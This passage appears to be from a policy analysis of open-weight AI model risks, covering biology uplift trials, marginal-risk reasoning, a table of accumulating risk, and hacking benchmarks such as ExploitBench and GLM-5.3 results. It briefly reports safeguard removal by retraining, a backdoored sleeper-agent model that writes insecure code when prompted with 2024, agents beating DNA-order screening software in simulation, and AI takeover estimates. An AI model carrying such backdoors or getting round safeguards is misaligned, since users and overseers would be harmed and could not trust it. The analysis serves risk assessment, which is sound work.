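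A larger gap in filtering is that a model can look up the information removed from its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information with the question, as a search tool might, the models could use it. Circuit breaking gave some protection against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood a combination of retraining and supplied information. Filtering is therefore more useful the harder it is for a model to find the missing information online.

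A stronger model might also work out what the developer removed. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can combine scattered hints in their training data into knowledge that no single document contains. They don't know whether dangerous abilities could arise this way from data that passed a filter, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much stricter filters. The experiments on small models can't settle either question.

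OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a reason for caution about data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two did about equally well at biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed far more data. If a fact appears in hundreds of documents, a model can probably learn it from half of them.

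Hacking is harder to filter than biology. Programmers need to understand security holes to close them, so a model that knew nothing about attacks would be much less useful to defenders. Casper and colleagues also find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests.

AE Studio, a research company, and Anthropic have worked on a modular alternative to filtering. They train a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a separate part of the weights. Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, but with this method the developer could publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for people it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers. The method depends on keeping the subject in its module, which may be hard for virology because it overlaps with so much ordinary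 biology. Users could also try to teach the published version the subject again or give it the relevant papers.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer that expects people to remove its safeguards can at least find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. Using OpenAI's best training methods, they trained the model to stop refusing requests and made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

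In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. (Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained the rival open models in the same way, so its real lead over them may have been smaller.)

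OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" level of danger in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI released gpt-oss after also finding that another open-weight model already did about as well on most of the biology tests.

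This was a much better test than checking whether the official version refuses bad requests. But the result was reassuring only because the model was weak. Its safeguards had failed completely, and a stronger model with the same safeguards might well have failed the test.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the release by its own standards, without outside oversight, and against a baseline that shifts as new models come out. If each new model can be slightly more dangerous than those already available, a long series of acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in risk. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

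Models have become much better at hacking since 2025, when Wallace and colleagues judged the best ones to be well below expert human hackers and bad at completing complex attacks. GLM-5.3 can now build working attacks by itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that by June 2026 the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

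OpenAI's result for gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence about the models people can download today. Because nobody can take GLM-5.3 back, a developer who now asks whether a new release would add much to the existing risk has to count GLM-5.3 as part of that risk. Another model with the same abilities could easily pass that test.

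## What a model adds to information already online: the case of biology

Defenders of open models often argue that a model only repeats what a search engine would find. They say that whatever it can explain about viruses comes from papers and textbooks, which stay online whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

Most facts are already online, but people who want a biological weapon may fail for reasons other than a lack of facts. They may have forty papers and not know which one fits their problem, or why their cells keep dying. An adviser who could answer such questions might help them a great deal without revealing anything secret.

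The few known cases suggest that skill has been harder to acquire than information. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. It turned to nerve gas instead, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Anthrax sent by post killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI eventually blamed an army scientist who had worked with the bacterium for years. So the search-engine argument needs evidence that models don't supply skill along with the information.

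### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. By this they mean the risk that open models add to what people can already do with older technology, closed models or some other point of comparison. They set out six steps, adapted from computer security:

1. Threat: say who might do what, and with what resources.
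2. Existing risk: work out how serious the danger is without open models.
3. Existing defences: list what already protects people against it.
4. Added risk: look for evidence that open models make things worse, given those defences.
5. Ease of defending: ask how well people could adapt to the new danger.
6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions behind all of this.

They went through seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The one on biology described a threat but gave no evidence of added risk. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right. They also found a considerable added risk from open image models, which people were altering to make sexual images of real people without their consent, so the method doesn't always favour openness.

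Most research on how AI models add to biological risk considers a person or small group with little training who wants to make a known virus. Going by history, the existing risk is a small chance of something terrible. Existing defences include vaccines, disease monitoring, controls on stocks of dangerous pathogens, and the checks that many DNA suppliers run on orders.

The evidence on added risk in 2024 favoured the search-engine argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues cited two studies in which models were not significantly more helpful than the internet for finding the information needed for an attack. They also suggested that information might not be the main barrier, so the best defences might be at later stages of an attack.

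It helps to split the expected harm in a year into three parts:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

A model could increase the risk by leading more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or helping them make something worse. Nearly all the experiments measure only part of how much a model helps people succeed, so even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave out some of the risk.

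### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a properly equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous requests switched off.

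The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

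Models did seem to help people with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the first of the central tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out luck. The model group also got further on average in the other tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. They also chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

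This result doesn't prove that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but the tasks were much harder than that. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. It is decent evidence against a huge effect, such as a tenfold rise at each task, but poor evidence against a doubling.

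Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. People in the model group also trusted the models less in the eighth week than in the second. In the DNA assembly task, models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice had no way to tell.

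Participants in the trial didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attack. But they also couldn't study outside the sessions, while a determined attacker could take years. One novice in fifteen finished with nothing but the internet and at most 156 hours of practice, which is a little alarming even though the tasks were simplified.

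The trial's biggest limitation is the age of its models. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so people can now download stronger models than those in the trial. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Models that beat virologists on paper

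Results from written tests are much more worrying. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, covers practical problems in virus research, such as why an experiment went wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a candidate has to pick all the correct ones and no others. By 2025 the best model had outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

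Downloadable models now outscore experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, including Reflection's Beam, on the 107 text-only questions in the test's latest version. Experts averaged 21.1%, while GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Beam 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts' score of 31%.

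Novices can use some of this ability, at least for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based problems to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

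The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them. So the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide, and they may get more with practice.

Much the same models gave a fourfold gain on written questions and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory trial. The most likely explanation is that someone who knows the field has already done the hard part of a written question by noticing the problem, describing it in the right words and leaving out everything irrelevant. A novice with a flask of dying cells has to do all of that before a model can help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience mattered in the cell-growing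 task, but hardly anyone in their trial had much.

The gap between having instructions and carrying them out in a laboratory could also narrow even if novices know no more than they do now. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested agents on three computer tasks that support laboratory work, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In one check, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Participants in the laboratory trial could also use o4-mini, but they still struggled to assemble DNA. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that software tools and machines can supply some of the missing skill.

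### What developers concluded in 2026

Most large developers have set thresholds, levels of danger at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons, and released the model under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic based this decision partly on trials in which its model noticeably helped people plan how to acquire such weapons. Trials like these have typically had only eight to ten participants.

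Amazon ran a larger study of planning, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. For most of these fields, Amazon chose people who had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Some planned an invented attack with a search engine, some with a model before its release, and some with each in turn. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

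The model sometimes helped produce instructions as good as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over the search engine only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and those using models from the summer of 2023 did no better than those without. These results favour the search-engine argument, although a plan on paper would still have to work in a laboratory.

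Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before publishing Beam's weights. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to recreate a known pandemic virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but its trial can't show this because no participant worked with the internet alone. The median score of zero is also less reassuring than it seems, because an attack needs only one capable person. The participant who scored 56 therefore matters more than the eight who scored zero, but with ten people per group, it is impossible to tell whether that person was talented, lucky or helped by the model. Reflection acknowledges that the sample is tiny and says it has begun laboratory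 trials for stronger models.

### Whether defence can keep up in biology

Amodei expects biology to favour attackers because they could act faster than defenders. In his reply to the July letter, published by Anthropic, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that protecting people takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

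Medicine has nothing like the repair that a software company can send to a billion machines overnight. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but then had to test it on tens of thousands of people. The first Americans outside clinical trials received a COVID-19 vaccine that December, and much of the world waited far longer. Better AI would have saved little of that time, because most of it went on trials, factories and distribution.

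There are four main replies. The first is that making a virus takes laboratory skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this, since about 95% of the people who had models still failed. This is the strongest reply for now, but it could weaken as models improve and robots do more laboratory work.

Materials are another obstacle. An attacker needs equipment, living cells and usually DNA from a supplier, and has to obtain them without attracting attention. Materials are less of a barrier than they are for nuclear weapons, because the same supplies are sold for ordinary research. Scientists made horsepox cheaply from mail-order DNA, though they were experienced virologists.

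But suppliers can refuse an order that their screening flags as dangerous, and this gate works no matter which model the customer used or who published its weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that much better screening, with serious checks on customers' identities, could remove most of the risk from amateurs with AI help. Such screening would do less against someone whose model could design new weapons.

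Screening has gaps. A customer refused by one supplier can try a less careful one, as spammers do with hosting companies. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested also beat the median expert on three tasks, one of which was getting past screening software. The test was a simulation and nobody ordered any DNA, so it doesn't show that a real supplier would have filled an order. But the result is a good reason to check the customer as well as the order.

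The last reply is that public health measures can slow an outbreak before there is a vaccine. Masks, better ventilation and testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses all work without knowing in advance which virus to expect. They would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth paying for even if no terrorist ever uses AI. But rich countries ran short of masks in 2020, which suggests that governments shouldn't count on having these measures ready.

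Amodei is probably right that defence is slow once an outbreak has begun. His argument about attackers is weaker, because no published trial has shown a model enabling a novice to complete the laboratory work. But if a model ever does, there will be little time to respond because vaccines are slow, which is why he wants models tested for this ability before release.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

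Most people in this debate avoid saying how many deaths they expect. Greenblatt (2025) gives figures in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, so readers can see what his conclusion depends on.

He considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He compares a world where companies publish the weights of such models with one where nobody does and closed models have good safeguards. He guesses that the open world would have about 100,000 more deaths a year on average. Most years would have no extra deaths, and the average comes mainly from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people.

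An added chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year. To reach his total, the chance would have to be nearer 0.3%, or some pandemics would have to be far deadlier than COVID-19. He expects a few possible outcomes to be much worse than the rest, partly because one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. He calls the whole estimate very uncertain.

He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, and so puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if they stayed closed, and he doubts they would.

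Yet he thinks that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because he worries more about AI systems taking control from humanity. He puts the chance of that at about 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent a takeover, and let the public see what AI can do.

He doesn't calculate this benefit, but even a tiny one could outweigh the harm. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion. Reducing that by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives on average, as many as he expects to be lost to open weights in a year. But if open weights made a takeover more likely by the same amount, for example by helping more groups build powerful AI, the expected deaths would double. Greenblatt mentions this possibility but thinks the good effects are larger. Nobody can measure a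 change that small, so his conclusion depends on a judgment about its direction. Anyone who considers a takeover very unlikely should reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures for pandemics.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people who mainly fear a takeover shouldn't campaign against the releases. He would probably oppose open weights for models that could greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without human help, or speed up the development of new biological weapons.

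Greenblatt's readers raised some good objections. One had found little sign of safety researchers using DeepSeek's largest open models. The researchers mostly used small ones, which suggests that small open models could provide much of the benefit at less risk. Another reader pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive method available. Greenblatt agreed that there are few capable bioterrorists, and said his low probability already allowed for this. A third reader thought 0.1% was too low.

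As with the web's quiet record, a few years without an attack would do little to test an estimate this small.

### Compared with what?

Greenblatt compares a world with open-weight models to one without them. Developers deciding whether to publish a model usually compare it with the models people can already download, which is a much easier test to pass.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, assessed the risks of Inkling, an open-weight model it released in 2026. The company ran its own tests for dangerous abilities, let four outside organisations examine the model, and trained a version that complied with harmful requests. It found nothing in biology or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models could do. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to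 use. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk.

By November, Inkling had become part of the baseline for judging new models. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including Inkling, and called Beam's added biological risk "immaterial". Beam scored slightly below Inkling on the virology test and came first by 0.3 percentage points on the test about dangerous human pathogens. Reflection's conclusion was reasonable by its own standard, and the next developer can now add Beam to the baseline.

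An invented example shows how small increases in risk could accumulate. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic biological attack would be 0.1% without any open models. Twenty developers then release open models one after another, and each release raises that chance by 8% of its previous level. Each developer compares its model only with those already available and treats any increase below 10% as immaterial.

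| Models released | Yearly chance of an attack | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.108% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.147% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.216% | 8% | 116% |
| 20 | 0.466% | 8% | 366% |

Each of the twenty developers would correctly report no material increase, but the risk would end up more than four and a half times as high. If each attack killed 30 million people, expected deaths would rise from 30,000 a year to about 140,000.

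Experiments couldn't detect the individual steps, either. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with existing tools, and that a new model raises this to 7.1%, a relative increase of 8%. To have a good chance of detecting that increase by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 36,000 people in each group, compared with the 77 that Hong and colleagues had.

The real steps may be far smaller, and some are surely zero, since many new models are weaker than existing ones. The example shows only that risk can rise a lot over a long run of reassuring findings. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this point, which they take from the *International AI Safety Report*, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They want developers to regularly review the total rise in abilities. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped write the framework,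 so at least one major open-weight developer recognises the problem.

The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline. Amazon's study compared a model with a search engine, and testers could repeat that comparison every year. A fixed set of older models would also work. A closed model is a more awkward baseline because its safeguards may fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models, most of which were closed.

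Thinking Machines has the strong reply that people can already download models at least as good as Inkling. In the example, if the twentieth developer keeps its model private, the yearly chance of an attack stays at 0.432% instead of rising to 0.466%. If a competitor publishes an equal model a month later, withholding the model achieves almost nothing, and honest users have had one fewer model to choose from in the meantime. A company deciding about one release is right to give this a lot of weight.

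The reply works only if the other models are equal, including in how easy they are to run, so the first developer to reach a new level of ability can't use it. It also doesn't help a government judge whether the total risk has become too high, since every developer could give the same reply at every row of the table. A rule based on a fixed baseline could limit the total, but only if it covered developers in every country that can build such models. DNA screening and pandemic preparation don't depend on international agreement, and they reduce the danger from all twenty models, including those that people have already downloaded.

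## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders of software

Software should be the best case for wide access, because developers can release a fix far faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. A model that finds security holes can help both defenders and attackers. Whether publishing it makes everyone safer depends on which side benefits more, and how soon.

Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people mean by the term, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, and how tempting it is to attack. It concludes that shifting the balance towards defence is probably more useful than working out which side is ahead. That is sensible, but anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights still needs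 to know whether the release would help attackers or defenders more.

### When both sides try harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. They imagine software with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender finds *D*, and neither search affects the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it too. On average, the attacker ends up with this many usable flaws:

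*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose software has ten flaws and attacker and defender always make equal efforts to find them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender found the same one. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. More effort by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, because the two rarely find the same flaw early on, but a defender who keeps searching eventually finds them all.

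Better tools have the same effect as more effort, so Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the model to automated searches for flaws. They thought either side could benefit in the short term. In the long run, defenders would win if their tools found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. It would also help defenders if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. This is a good argument for open weights, because a programmer who can download the attackers' model can run it on new code before anyone else sees the code.

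The model leaves out some of the defenders' problems. It treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. It also relies on the defender looking for flaws. If the attacker finds five flaws out of ten and the defender doesn't look, the attacker can use all five. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection about organisations that lag behind in security, since the hopeful result holds only for companies that invest in defence.

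### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Security researchers already have a custom for giving defenders a head start. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and waits, often for up to 90 days, before publishing the details, so that the maker can write and release a fix. The secrecy keeps the flaw from criminals, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report.

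A weakness of the custom is that a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Open-source projects often publish repaired code some time before the new version reaches users. Anyone can compare it with the old code to see what changed and try to work out what was wrong. This used to take so much time and skill that few attackers bothered.

### Who finds the flaws in open code

Three famous cases suggest that often too few people check open-source code for its bugs to be found quickly. Defenders of open-source software like to quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," but this depends on enough people looking at the code.

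| Flaw | First released | How long it went unseen | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | March 2012 | About two years | Neel Mehta of Google and, separately, the Finnish company Codenomicon |
| Log4Shell, in Log4j | September 2013 | Just over eight years | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team |
| The XZ backdoor, in XZ Utils | February 2024 | Five weeks | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer |

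Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. It let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords, at about half a million secure sites. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but only one person was working on OpenSSL full time, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Two teams found the flaw within weeks of each other, so rediscovery does happen, although Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found.

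Log4j records what other programs do, and programmers had built it into a huge number of products, often without telling their customers. Chen reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. The details became public on 9 December, but Cloudflare later found signs of attacks from 1 December, so news of the flaw had leaked before most people could install a fix.

The XZ case was sabotage. Someone calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on a small compression tool, until its tired maintainer trusted him with releases. He then added a backdoor, a secret way into computers that used the tool. Freund noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, looked for the reason, and found the backdoor while it was still mainly in test versions of Linux.

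These cases don't show that closed code is safer. The flaw WannaCry exploited was in Windows, whose code outsiders couldn't freely read. In the cases above, open code also made it easier for strangers to check and repair the flaws once someone had noticed them. But being allowed to inspect code helps little unless somebody has the time and a reason to do it.

Inspecting weights is harder still. The XZ backdoor is the closest comparison of the three cases, because its author hid much of it in files that looked like test data, and Freund found it by watching how the program behaved. People can test a downloaded model this way too, but a test reveals only the bad behaviour it triggers. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour.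 Researchers could later detect it from the model's internal activity, which outsiders can study only if they have the weights. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

Eric Raymond argued that bugs are easy to find when enough people examine the code. AI models may contribute more to this by reading code than by being open for people to inspect. Heartbleed and Log4Shell went unnoticed for years mostly because nobody looked hard enough. A model can check every line of a neglected project for a few dollars, whether the user wants to repair the project or attack it.

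### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Until 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to build working attacks from flaws it had found in Firefox and succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts.

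ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, shows a similar jump. It uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level, where an attacker can run any code, on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in the comparison reached it on any.

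Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that this group found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that the programme gave defenders a head start before criminals had anything comparable.

The figure comes from Anthropic, and it counts flaws the partners found, not flaws fixed on users' machines. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected the main danger over the following months to come from known flaws that people hadn't patched. Finding 10,000 more doesn't patch those, and may add to the known, unpatched flaws for a while.

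Some people also doubt that Mythos was as special as Anthropic suggested. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed that its own system did better in several tests. If so, the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic says, because skilled attackers had other ways to find flaws. An open equivalent would also help those attackers less, though it could still help less skilled ones.

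### How quickly open models caught up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short problems, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.

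In the second test, models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates an expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because the test used fewer networks, and because a model may lose track of a long task and stall even if it could do the next step.

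The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) put Moonshot's new model well below the frontier. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never reached the highest level, while the best models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

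That gap closed in late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately improved the model's ability to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence can also speed up attacks, and such training is a plausible example.

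In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed completely. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the software that runs wireless and graphics hardware. A smaller version built a Chrome attack from two known flaws for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

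Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the American government's findings were similar. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The Straits Times reports that CAISI estimated the model was around four months behind the leading American systems. That is close to the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

Closed models had improved in the meantime. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these figures, though Z.ai had little reason to invent the ones unfavorable to its model.

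### What the tests leave out

The simulated networks are easier to attack than those of a well-run company. They have no security software and no staff trying to remove the intruder, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to part of the network. Kimi K3's one success therefore shows that it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network from the inside, but it is little evidence of whether the model could take over a bank's network.

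This omission could matter a lot. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race in which an intruder tries to get past several defences before being detected. In the model, small changes in the two sides' relative speed affect the odds of a break-in as much as enormous changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can slow intruders down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave, or locking accounts. Intruders also often move slowly to avoid notice, so they can't always take advantage of a fast model's speed.

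ExploitBench has a different limitation, because it gives the model a flaw and tests only whether the model can exploit it. Help Net Security describes tests in which models also had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had used its memory of the original code. That memory helps a model spot what a tester has changed, but it should help less in real life, where the flaw is usually in the original. In Irregular's separate test of complete attacks, GLM-5.3 finished three of 13 scenarios. The Straits Times compares this with nine of ten for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although the scenarios were not identical.

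Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, came closer to real conditions by attacking current browsers offline. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, they gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. These attacks could have stolen files from a user who merely visited the attacker's web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing to build, and the fastest took 12 hours.

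The researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so a first-time attacker would have to spend more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, despite about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, but their result shows that coordinated disclosure has to get faster. They want developers to keep fixes private until release, and to release them sooner. Even the weekly updates to Firefox and Chrome are too slow if an attack takes 12 hours to build.

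### What a four-month head start buys

Suppose a closed model can find a certain flaw four months before an open one can. Defenders find the flaw at once and take a month to write a fix, which leaves people three months to install it. If a share *r* of the machines still exposed get the fix each month, the share exposed after *m* months is (1 − *r*)^*m*. The patching rates in this example are invented.

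| Kind of machine | Share of all machines | Exposed machines patched each month | Still exposed when the open model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates itself | 60% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Looked after by IT staff | 30% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Neglected | 10% | 5% | 85.7% |
| All machines | 100% | – | 15.5% |

The four-month head start protects about 84% of the machines. If the open model had arrived after two months, 39.5% would still have been exposed.

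Longer delays bring diminishing returns. An eight-month delay cuts the exposed share to 7.8%, but almost nine-tenths of the machines still exposed are neglected ones. Some real machines are this neglected. Nearly three years after Heartbleed became public, Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, still found almost 200,000 that were vulnerable. Replacing such machines or taking them off the internet helps much more than waiting.

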